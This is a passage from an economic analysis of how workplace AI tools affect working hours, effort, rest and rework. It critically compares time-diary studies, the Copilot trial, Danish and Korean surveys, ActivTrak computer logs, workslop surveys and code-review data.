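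Jiang and colleagues concluded that downsizing, which leaves remaining staff to do the work of those who left, was unlikely to explain the longer hours. Between 2004 and 2023, employment did not fall in more exposed occupations. LinkedIn career histories showed more people leaving for better jobs but no increase in involuntary departures. Glassdoor reviewers in exposed occupations did not complain more about losing their jobs either.

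This holds better for the whole economy than for any one firm, since employment in an occupation can stay level while one company cuts its team and another hires. It is also weak evidence about the layoffs since 2024, which came after the data ended and began in the sector that the researchers left out.

Among listed firms, Jiang and colleagues found that sales per employee, their measure of labour productivity, were higher where the workforce was more exposed to AI. Longer hours alone would raise this measure, because it counts output per worker, not per hour. They also estimated that one extra weekly hour per employee was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in return on assets. However, they had predicted those hours from AI exposure, so the estimate can't separate profit due to longer hours from profit due to better tools.

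### Doubts about the size of the effect

An increase of 3.75 hours a week is very large for the first year of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33% of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in highly exposed jobs used it, nobody in less exposed jobs did, and only users changed their hours, each user would have had to work about 11 more hours a week to produce that average. Non-users may also have worked longer to keep up, but it's hard to believe this happened on such a scale within months.

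Later figures on actual use make the estimate look even larger. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers had used AI on the job by March 2026. Among those who had used it in the previous week, more than half said it had saved them two hours or less. The extra work in the diaries would have exceeded the time most users save even now, with much better tools than those of 2023. Extra work can exceed the time saved if AI makes new tasks worth doing, but this would need an unusually strong response.

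The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours, and the lower end is much more plausible. When Jiang and colleagues split the diaries by how much generative AI helps with an occupation's tasks, both groups showed a larger effect than the full sample. This can happen because they adjusted each group separately for differences between places, industries and occupations, but the pattern suggests that the result depends a good deal on those adjustments.

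The comparison covers only one year before ChatGPT and one year after it, so it can't show whether exposed occupations were already changing. They may have been, because many were office jobs in which employers were still settling how much people could work from home. The software company ActivTrak found that among people who worked at weekends, weekend hours rose in 2022 by 31% in the technology industry and 53% in media, according to Fortune (2023). Almost all of that year came before ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues compared people within the same industry and state. This removes shocks that affect a whole industry or state, but not changes that affect only some of its occupations, such as a hospital's billing clerks but not its nurses.

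The longer study, covering 2004 to 2023, has far more data but uses "AI" in a different sense. Its patents include handwriting annotation from 2000, auto-completion from 2002 and multi-touch gestures from 2013. Occupations that score high against these patents use computers a lot, so the results may reflect two decades of office computing more than anything specific to AI. The estimate also depends on the scoring method. An older technique based on word frequencies gave about 2.45 extra hours within occupations, more than twice the main estimate. The paper reports the correlation between the two scores as 0.51 in its main text and 0.83 in its appendix.

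We should therefore be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size. One extra hour a week within occupations is plausible for computing in general, but the 3.75 extra hours after ChatGPT need confirmation from data on people who actually used it. Such data exist for more recent years, including Tech Times UK's report of longer workday spans among AI users. However, *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) notes that early research in Denmark found only modest effects of AI chatbots on the labour market.

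### When AI makes effort cheaper

Fahn and colleagues, economists at the University of Hong Kong, start from a similar point but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about effort. In their model, AI makes all work easier, but it helps more with passable work than with excellent work. A chatbot can draft an adequate report in a minute, while checking every claim in it still takes an afternoon. Workers are therefore more tempted to settle for adequate work.

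Suppose careful work always produces a good result, worth 60 to the firm, and quick work does so 60% of the time. Careful work costs the worker 20 in effort and quick work costs her 10. The firm can't see which she chose, so it pays her only for a good result, and it can't fine her for a bad one. A payment of 25 is just enough for her to choose careful work, since she nets 5 either way. The firm then earns 35.

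AI now cuts the worker's cost of careful work to 18 and of quick work to 4. At the old payment, careful work leaves her with 7 and quick work with 11, so she switches to quick work. To get careful work, the firm would have to pay her 35, which would leave it with 25. It earns more by paying her a flat 4 for quick work, which brings in 36 on average and leaves a profit of 32. Although the tool reduced the cost of both kinds of work, average output has fallen from 60 to 36, the firm has lost 3 and the worker has lost 5.

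A statistician who saw only the output would conclude that the tool had made the worker less productive. Intensification causes the opposite error, and the model doesn't show how common either one is. Fahn and colleagues cite experiments in which AI helped weaker performers most. These support their assumption about costs but don't show that firms have redesigned jobs in this way. The worker in their model chooses a level of effort, not a number of hours, so a "bad job" of this kind could still have a long day.

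The two models disagree mainly about whether AI makes effort easier or harder to observe. Jiang and colleagues assume that it gives employers a clearer signal of effort, as when call-centre software records every conversation. Fahn and colleagues assume that it makes good results weaker evidence of effort, because a polished report no longer proves that anyone worked hard on it. Both can be true in the same office. An employer may know exactly how long an employee was at her keyboard but have little idea how carefully she read what the AI wrote. The employee then has a reason to work longer hours and take less care. Where output targets stay fixed, she may instead use the time AI saves to rest, which is how *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* interprets the slightly higher share of on-the-job leisure among AI users.

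### Unpaid time on enjoyable tasks

People also work longer because they enjoy their work. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) models jobs in which workers choose to spend unpaid time on the tasks they enjoy. In these jobs, one badly done task lowers the value of the whole product. Economists call such jobs O-ring jobs, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

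A firm in this model can pay for the complete set of tasks, or for a minimum amount of time on each and let workers add more. Gans finds that the two contracts cost the same in wages if they lead to the same work, so the firm doesn't save money by letting people do the enjoyable parts for free. But a minimum can't stop workers from spending too long on a favourite task. A firm may therefore automate that task to limit the time people spend on it, separately from any saving in labour. A suitably detailed salary contract avoids this problem.

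Two jobs with the same payroll record and the same AI technology can involve different amounts of work, which matters for measuring productivity. A programmer might spend Sunday evening trying out an agent on an idea of her own. If the idea ends up in the product, her unrecorded evening raises the firm's labour productivity, and she may be happy about it. The Berkeley study described people who sent prompts in the evening for much the same reason. A model can't be used to count such evenings, and a firm that bans unpaid overtime would not necessarily find out about them.

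### Long hours at AI companies

The most extreme reports of long hours come from the companies that build AI. A "996" schedule runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours a week. The term comes from Chinese technology companies, and China ruled the practice illegal in 2021. By the summer of 2025, some startups in the San Francisco Bay Area expected similar hours, according to Fortune (2025). In *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2025) described weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm across AI startups. Some researchers at the large AI laboratories work even longer, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report.

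These accounts come mostly from interviews, and people with unusual schedules are more likely to talk about them. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* offers a more systematic measure. Ramp, which issues company credit cards, compared when employees bought restaurant meals and takeaways in the first eight months of 2024 and 2025. At San Francisco companies, a larger share of purchases fell between noon and midnight on Saturdays in 2025. The increase was about a quarter as large in New York and small nationally. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, estimated on KQED, a San Francisco radio station, that perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 more people in the city were working weekends.

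Meal purchases are an imperfect sign of work, since a company may have started paying for Saturday lunches that staff used to buy themselves. Ramp's customers also tend to adopt technology early. But the increase appeared outside the software industry too, so it isn't limited to a few AI startups. Card records can't show whether AI tools, competition or the city's fashion for long hours caused it.

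Job advertisements suggest that demands for long hours or an intense pace are concentrated in a few firms. *The 996 Question*, by the job board Fast AI Startup Jobs, searched 28,406 open positions at AI startups in August 2026 for mentions of long hours, weekend work or an intense pace, and found them in 4.7%. More than half of those positions were posted by 14 companies, and about five in six of the companies with open jobs had posted none. The count probably misses many demanding employers, because a company can expect 70 hours a week without putting it in writing. It also includes milder phrases such as "expect an intense pace", so the share that advertises a 996 schedule must be smaller.

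The wording appeared in 7.5% of advertisements from firms that build AI infrastructure, such as data centres, but in only 1.7% from makers of developer tools. Several of the companies that used it most make physical products, including home batteries and nuclear reactors. Construction deadlines seem a likelier explanation for much of this wording than AI coding tools. If the tools were the main reason for long hours, one would expect software companies to use it more.

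Long hours at the AI laboratories also don't fit neatly with the idea that bargaining power shortens the week. Their researchers are among the most sought-after employees in the world, and some have become multimillionaires, yet several told the *Journal* that they had no time to enjoy the money. The substitution effect could explain this, if an extra hour of work now might be worth a great deal later, and so could enjoyment of the work. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, spoke of trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", and called it the most interesting scientific question in the world.

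AI may lengthen the working day even for engineers who do not work on it. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told reporters that the company had moved computing resources to AI projects and that engineers on other teams often worked through the night when their systems failed, according to TechSpot. Google declined to comment. If his account is right, AI lengthened those engineers' hours without helping them produce anything.

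People often look to AI startups for proof of what a small team with AI can do. Suppose one produces twice as much per employee as a conventional rival, but its staff work 72 hours a week while the rival's work 40. Its output per hour is then only 11% higher.

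## Where the time saved by AI goes

A worker who saves an hour with AI can do more of the same work, do other tasks, rest during paid hours or work a shorter day. Studies of saved time often disagree, partly because each measurement method detects only some of these uses. Suppose a claims handler settles 16 insurance claims in an eight-hour day, and an AI tool lets her settle them in seven hours. Her efficiency, the A in Y = A × E × H × N, has risen by 14% on those claims, but what a researcher observes depends on how the claims handler uses the spare hour.

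| Use of the saved hour | Claims per day | Time from first to last computer activity | Output per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims | 18.3 | Unchanged | +14% |
| Other tasks | 16 | Unchanged | Up, if anyone counts the other tasks |
| Rest between claims | 16 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Going home early | 16 | One hour shorter | +14% if payroll shows seven hours, otherwise unchanged |

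None of the four uses of the saved time requires extra effort. A researcher counting claims finds a gain only in the first row, and one studying payroll hours can find a change only in the last.

### Less email, in the day and in the evening

The best evidence that AI frees time at work comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot licences to about half of its participants, chosen at random, and maintained this split for about six months. Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote.

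People with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group, from a starting average of 11.7 hours. That figure includes people who hardly used Copilot, since the average licence holder used it in only 41% of weeks. For regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the licence made no difference to people who used Copilot less often, and so attributes everyone's savings to the regular users.

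A licence also reduced email outside normal working hours by 18 minutes a week, from a starting average of 2.2 hours, and regular users cut it by an estimated 50 minutes. Because the firms assigned licences at random, differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't can't explain the result. This is good evidence that an AI tool can reduce work outside normal hours. But the after-hours figure covers only email, so it would miss the late prompts that people described in the Berkeley study.

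The trial doesn't show where the saved time went. People replied to about as many email conversations as before and completed about the same number of documents. They spent no less time in meetings and not significantly more in Microsoft Word. Regular users did cut the average time to finish a document written with colleagues by about three days, from twelve. They also gained almost four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, defined as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without opening an email. That time could have included other work, phone calls or breaks.

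Microsoft makes Copilot, its marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers worked for its research arm. Random assignment limits how far this could bias the comparison. The size of the saving also depends on how the software counts email time. It treats a run of messages as one session if the gaps between them are no longer than 15 minutes. It therefore records nearly an hour of email for someone who opens six messages ten minutes apart while writing a report, but perhaps ten minutes for someone who reads all six together. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, and regular users opened about 21 fewer messages a week out of 158, probably because they read summaries instead. Some of the measured saving may reflect these changes in habit rather than less work.

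The typical licence holder had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the others had little reason to expect faster replies from her. They might start to expect them once a whole department has the tool. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference between people with more and fewer licensed colleagues, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot.

The averages also hide differences between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by Dillon, Jaffe and two others, reports that time in meetings rose by 26 minutes a week, or 13%, at six firms and fell sharply at some others. One or two of these results may be due to chance, since the researchers tested dozens of firms, but Copilot may well increase meeting time at some companies and reduce it at others.

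### Other tasks or a rest

A Danish study provides more direct evidence of what people do with saved time. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot. Because most used one only every third or fourth day, this came to 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

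*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updated the results. About 85% of users said they had moved saved time to other tasks, and about 30% said they had used it to do more of the same task. Fewer than 10% reported extra breaks or leisure. The answers overlap because people could choose more than one.

Official Danish records show no change in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Any difference in recorded hours or earnings was close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2% up to December 2024. The first version of the paper, which used records up to June 2024, ruled out effects larger than 1%. If every user had worked one recorded hour less a week, their hours would have fallen by 2.8%. The data exclude a fall of that size, as well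 as anything like the 11% longer week that Jiang and colleagues estimated from American time diaries for the first year of ChatGPT. However, diaries include evening work that Danish payroll records would not include, and a salaried employee who leaves early on Friday may have the same recorded hours as before.

The first version estimated that only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains reached them as higher pay, so the extra income would do little to shorten their hours.

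New work took up some of the saved time. About 8% of chatbot users at workplaces without any AI policy, tools or training said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% at workplaces with active programmes. Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported new work because of chatbots. Some teachers, for example, now had to look for homework that students had written with AI. Such work takes time but doesn't necessarily add to what the employer or its customers get, so time spent on "other tasks" isn't the same as more output. The Danish figures also don't measure how fast anyone worked.

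Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh of the Bank of Korea reached a very different conclusion in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, which found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved with AI and the change in their output. They surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. The 37% who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, equivalent to 1.4% across all workers. About half of these users saved little or no time, while a few saved more than 20%. A typical user made about 70% of their total time saving on a single task.

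Suh and Oh argue that workers took most of the gain as on-the-job leisure. They asked people how many hours they spent at work and how many of those they worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and found that AI raised the share of time at work spent resting by 1.3 percentage points. They explain this with a model in which people value pay, leisure and fulfilling tasks. A salaried worker with a fixed quota earns nothing extra by exceeding it, so she has an incentive to finish sooner and rest.

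If users in the Korean study rested in all the time they saved, their efficiency rose by about 4% but their labour productivity did not rise. Resting in the time saved is the opposite of intensification, so the study is the clearest evidence against assuming that extra effort generally inflates the reported gains from AI.

But the evidence that people mainly used the saved time to rest is weaker than that summary suggests. The increase in rest is a share of all time at work, while the 3.8% saving is a share of time spent working. If the two figures are comparable, rest accounts for under half of the saved time unless people were working for less than about two-thirds of their hours. The remainder must have gone into other tasks or shorter days. The paper also reports that professionals saved the most time of any occupational group, at 2.8%, yet the average for all users is 3.8%. These figures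 can't both be right if they describe the same kind of user.

The output figures have problems too. About 36% of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI, a surprisingly high share for a tool many people use by choice. Two-fifths of them blamed inexperience with it. Others may have misunderstood a question about their "individual output" and left out whatever the AI had produced. For each 1% of time saved, the estimated change in output lies between a fall and a rise of about 0.3%. It would be about 1% if workers had spent all the saved time on more of the same work. The difference could be due to rest or to errors in people's estimates.

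The two studies' findings may conflict less than their conclusions do. Suh and Oh asked about output separately for each task. An office worker who now drafts letters in half the time and spends the time saved visiting customers would correctly answer that her output of letters had not changed. Her extra visits would count only if she had listed customer visits among her main tasks. Many of the Danes who moved saved time to other work would therefore have looked much the same in the Korean data as people who rested.

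The surveys also measured rest differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly what they did with the time, and because the invitation came from the national statistics office, some respondents may have preferred not to admit that they took longer breaks. Suh and Oh could infer rest from two separate answers about hours, so respondents didn't have to say that AI had let them relax. Occupation may also matter, since the Danish survey covered only jobs highly exposed to AI, while the Korean one covered the whole workforce.

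Korean AI users who saved more time were also happier with their work, even after Suh and Oh adjusted for changes in output. This is consistent with their using the saved time to rest, though they could also have moved on to more interesting tasks. A 3.8% time saving was associated with a small improvement in satisfaction, about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The results of American surveys from 2026 differ again. In Hubstaff's October poll, more people used their saved time to finish work earlier than to take on more tasks. Zoom, which sells video-meeting software with AI features, surveyed more than 1,000 knowledge workers with the polling firm Morning Consult. Of those who used AI, 76% said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, and most of them used the time to step away from their desks (Royle, 2026, *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI*). Rest may have become more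 common than it was in Denmark in 2024, though the surveys are too different to establish a trend.

### How a shorter workday can contain twice as much email

The figures people most often cite as evidence that AI adds to work come from ActivTrak, a company that logs what people do on their computers. *State of the Workplace* (ActivTrak, 2026) compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time in email rose by 104%, time in chat and messaging by 145%, and time in business management tools by 94%. No type of activity fell. Yet the same report found that the average workday had become 2% shorter, from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025.

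These results describe different groups of people. The shorter workday is an average for 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies, whether or not they used AI. The before-and-after comparison covers about 6% as many people, at 376 companies. Longer days in such a small group could easily have no visible effect on the larger average.

Workday length and time in email also measure different things. The report defines a "workday" as the time between the first and last activity on a person's computer, including lunch and other breaks. Time in email can double without the workday getting longer, especially if email time was low to begin with. Someone who goes from 5 to 10 minutes a day on email has doubled her email time and used an extra 1% of her day.

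Chat time appears to have been very low before people adopted AI. In the report's before-and-after group, time in collaboration tools, which ActivTrak defines as including chat and messaging as well as meetings, rose by only 5%. If chat rose by 145% and meeting time didn't fall, chat made up at most about 3.5% of collaboration time before adoption. The average employee in the full sample spent 52 minutes a day on collaboration in 2025. If the smaller group was similar, its increase in chat came to less than three minutes a day.

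How ActivTrak calculated the averages could also matter. Suppose one person's email time rises 300%, from 1 minute to 4, and another's falls 10%, from 60 minutes to 54. The average of the two percentage changes is a 145% rise, although their combined email time fell by about 5%. ActivTrak published percentages for these categories without the minutes behind them, so this can't be ruled out. Its account of the results is also inconsistent. The press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), puts the increases across work applications at between 27% and 346%, a range that excludes the 5% for collaboration.

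A more serious weakness is that the comparison has no control group. Use of many of these tools was rising anyway, and collaboration time in the full sample grew by 34% in two years. People may also start using AI when they get a new project, promotion or job, all of which bring more email. A person who adopts AI in September will have a summer holiday in the "before" period. The average employee spent only 0.8% of total hours in AI tools in 2025, or about four minutes a day. That little use could hardly double everyone's email, although the figure may leave out AI features built into other software.

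One of ActivTrak's comparisons does include people who didn't adopt AI. Daily focus time, meaning uninterrupted work on a single task, fell by 23 minutes, or 9%, among AI users and barely changed among non-users. This is better evidence of an effect than the email figures, but the two groups may have been in different jobs. The drop also contrasts with the Copilot trial, in which people gained longer stretches without email. But the two measures differ, since switching between a report and a chatbot reduces focus time by ActivTrak's definition even if the person never opens their email.

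Across the full sample, the average workday shrank by 9 minutes, but the time people spent in software and on websites that count as productive rose by 19 minutes, to 6 hours 36 minutes. The rest of the day, which includes breaks and work away from the computer, therefore shrank by 28 minutes. This is a sign of intensification, but the average can't show that AI was responsible, and "productive" time doesn't measure output. Productive time would also rise if people moved a paper task onto a screen, or if an employer reclassified ChatGPT as a work tool.

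Average productive time also rose on weekends, by 46% to 4 hours 37 minutes on Saturdays and by 58% to 3 hours 58 minutes on Sundays. These must be averages for people who worked on those days, so they don't show that more people are working weekends. They would also rise if people who worked only an hour or two stopped working weekends. ActivTrak also reported that "burnout risk" fell to 5% of employees, but it bases that label on long hours rather than exhaustion. The label applies to people who spend more than 75% of the year well above their employer's daily target for productive hours.

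### Whether busier people use more AI

In October 2026 the company released a second analysis, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. It covers 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from April to September, which includes the period when many offices began to use AI agents. According to Tech Times UK, the average workday of AI users, from first to last activity, was 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used the tools, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users.

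Busier people may use more AI. ActivTrak classed people as heavy users if they spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, which is easier to reach in a long day at the computer. Part-time staff and people who spend half their day away from a desk would tend to fall among the non-users and lower that group's average. To tell whether AI itself makes people busier, a researcher would have to follow the same people before and after they got the tools and compare them with similar colleagues who did not get them.

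The figures give some reason to doubt that AI lengthened the workday. Heavy users worked 18 minutes longer outside scheduled hours than non-users. Work outside scheduled hours made up 32.3% of heavy users' workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If these percentages refer to the same workdays, heavy users worked about 8.4 hours a day, the bottom of the range for AI users, and the 90-minute gap must come from people who used AI less. If every extra hour with the tools lengthened the day, we would expect the largest gap among heavy users.

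Another ActivTrak analysis, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), found the same pattern a few months earlier, using data on 120,620 people from late 2025 to mid-2026. The most intensive AI users, who made up 2% of the total, worked an average of 6 hours 46 minutes a day, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for more moderate users. Altemus concluded that deep use of AI brings shorter workdays. But the comparison is no better evidence of cause than the October one, because the heaviest users may have different jobs or shorter contracts.

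Altemus also found that AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, and that this gap hardly changed over three quarters. She took this as proof of a lasting gain. But the gap would also have stayed steady if AI users had always spent more time at their screens. If the tools had caused it, it might have grown as people gained experience and the tools improved.

ActivTrak's results also vary too much between releases to support a firm estimate. ActivTrak (2025) put the difference in workdays between AI users and others at 8 minutes, less than a tenth of the largest gap the company reported in October 2026. Both workdays in Altemus's analysis are shorter than the non-users' workday in the October sample, although the two periods overlap. The March 2026 report counted 80% of employees as AI users, while more than half of the people in the mid-year analysis were non-users.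 Changes in samples and definitions evidently affect these figures at least as much as AI does.

News reports overstated the October finding by treating the whole workday as time worked. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, wrote that AI users "put in up to 90 minutes more work each day". Someone who goes to a gym class at 2 p.m. and answers a message at 8 p.m. has a long workday by ActivTrak's measure, even if she worked for only six hours. The Zoom survey suggests that such breaks are common among AI users. One study could therefore record a person as resting in the time AI saves her, while another records AI as having lengthened her day.

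Heavy users' work was more fragmented. They had 37.8 minutes of uninterrupted focus at a time, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. They switched applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for non-users, a difference of about 15%, or roughly one extra switch a day. People who used AI inside their main software switched only 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. How a company installs its AI tools may affect interruptions more than whether it has them.

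ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees and planning headcount, so it benefits when employers worry about how their staff use AI. That interest doesn't clearly favour finding longer or shorter workdays, and the company has published both results. In its reports, it does consistently advise employers to measure more. The March report calls the lack of data on AI's effects the "AI Measurement Gap", which ActivTrak's products are meant to close. The company's logs are still a more reliable record of when a computer was in use than people's memories, and with a proper comparison group, researchers could use them to answer many of the questions that the surveys leave open.

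### The studies compared

Of these studies, the Copilot trial gives the best evidence on whether AI can save time, and the Danish study gives the best evidence on whether recorded hours have changed. Both cover chatbots and assistants from before 2025, and neither shows what happens when one person supervises several agents, or when a whole department adopts the tools and its manager raises the targets. A firm could find out by giving agents to randomly chosen teams rather than individuals and recording their output, total hours and breaks, which would cover all four uses of saved time in one study.

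| Study | Design | Tools | Period | Direction of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Randomised trial, 7,137 workers at 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot | September 2023 to October 2024 | Less email in the day and evening; meetings unchanged | No measure of total hours or overall output |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of 25,000 Danes linked to official records; users compared with non-users | AI chatbots, mainly ChatGPT | November 2022 to December 2024 | Saved time goes mostly to other tasks; recorded hours unchanged | Misses unrecorded hours and changes of pace |
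| Suh and Oh | Representative survey of 5,512 Koreans | Generative AI of any kind | May to June 2025 | Less working time, more rest, no link with output | Relies on workers' own estimates |
| ActivTrak, full sample | Computer logs of 163,638 employees | All workplace software | 2023 to 2025 | Slightly shorter workday with fewer gaps | Can't separate AI from other changes |
| ActivTrak, before and after adoption | Computer logs of 10,584 AI users | AI tools of any kind | 180 days on each side of adoption | More time in email, chat and other tools | No control group; percentages without minutes |
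| Altemus | Computer logs of 120,620 people, grouped by AI use | AI tools of any kind | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | More productive time among users; shorter workdays for the heaviest users than for moderate ones | Groups may differ in job and contract |
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | Computer logs of 9,140 knowledge workers, grouped by AI use | AI tools of any kind | April to September 2026 | Longer workdays among users | Busier people may use more AI; breaks count as part of the day |

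## Checking, correcting and redoing AI output

Studies of time saved with AI mostly track the person using the tool, but her colleagues may have to spend extra time on what she produces. Suppose a manager uses AI to write a report in 30 minutes instead of 90. The report is longer and vaguer than one she would have written herself, so each of its three readers needs 15 extra minutes to understand it and check the figures. She saves 60 minutes and the readers lose 45, so the team saves 15. She could accurately report in a survey that AI saved her an hour, but the team saved only a quarter of that. With a fourth reader, the team would save no time. Even with three readers, the company would lose money if they earned over a third more per hour than the manager.

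Rework is the time people spend checking, correcting or redoing AI output. It leads to intensification if they hurry to fit it in, and to work extension if they stay late. They may instead do less of their own work, which lowers the team's output, or skim the AI output and leave its mistakes for someone to find later.

### From prompt to repair

A programmer asks an AI tool to draft a code change. She tests the draft and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. A colleague usually reviews it and may ask for corrections. After approval, she merges the change and closes the ticket (the entry in the team's task list). If a fault turns up three months later, whoever is on duty repairs it.

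| Step | Who spends the time | What the firm usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and draft | Author | Lines of code; hours saved, if a survey asks |
| Testing the draft | Author | Nothing |
| Review | Colleague | Number of reviews and days until approval, but not minutes of reading |
| Corrections | Author and colleague | More saved changes, which look like activity |
| Merging | Author | A merged pull request and a closed ticket |
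| Later repair | Whoever is on duty | Another pull request and another closed ticket |

If an AI tool introduces more faults, the team closes more tickets to repair them, and a manager who counts tickets sees a gain. Faulty memos also create extra work, but less of it is recorded, since few firms log how long readers spend on an attachment or how many people write back to ask what it means.

How much checking is worth doing depends on what a missed error costs. If a tool saves 30 minutes per document but lets one extra error through in every ten documents, it stops paying once an error takes more than five hours to put right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calls this threshold the breakeven defect cost, and uses a model from search theory to show how a stopwatch can mislead. In the model, a person should keep checking until another minute would save less than a minute's worth of later damage.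 Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If she thinks the AI makes only 1/m as many errors as it really does, she stops too early, and her overall loss in minutes is:

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 10 and m = 3, she saves 11 minutes of checking but causes 20 minutes' worth of extra damage. Anyone timing her would record the 11 minutes saved and miss the net loss of 9 minutes.

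### Workslop

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published a survey about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers said they had received workslop in the previous month, and that they estimated losing 1 hour 56 minutes per incident. BetterUp estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

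According to AB magazine, recipients spent only about 20 minutes more on each incident than they would have if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of those two hours, and the annual cost falls from $9 million to about $1.5 million. BetterUp nevertheless describes $9 million as a minimum, because the figure excludes damaged relationships and staff turnover.

Respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If this average includes the 60% who did not report receiving any in the past month, the rest must have put the share at nearly 39% on average, which is hard to believe. If it covers only people who had received some, the share across the whole sample is about 6%.

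The survey relied on recipients to judge the quality of the work and whether AI had produced it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote poor memos and slide decks long before AI, and a reader annoyed by one may now be quick to blame a chatbot. Estimates of how many people send workslop also vary. Axios reported that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality, while BetterUp says 53% of employees send workslop at least some of the time. The figures probably come from different questions.

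BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. It says on its page that trust within teams and a confident attitude to AI reduce workslop, and that its platform helps employers develop both. This is a reason to be wary of the cost estimate, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Other surveys suggest that the complaint is real, though not universal. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to the recipient. One objected to colleagues who send AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of workslop comes from peers, the most common source, while 18% goes from staff up to their managers. Managers' time usually costs more,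 so the same 15 minutes of reading offsets more of the sender's savings.

Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* estimates that people spend about four hours on rework for every ten they gain from AI. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, based the estimate on its own research. By this estimate, six of the ten hours remain as a gain.

### Who reviews the extra code

Software companies keep much better records of review than other employers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But firms did not resolve significantly more tickets or complete significantly more projects.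 A ticket counts as resolved only when the code is in use. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

Review seems to have held output back. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Using a machine-learning estimate of how long each ticket would take an engineer, Chen and Stratton found no sign that tickets had come to contain more work. Resolved tickets are an imperfect measure of output, though, since a programmer with an agent may fix a small fault without opening a ticket. The data are also compatible with a worthwhile gain of several per cent.

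One company got past the bottleneck by changing how it reviewed code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

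The reviewers coped mostly by looking less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

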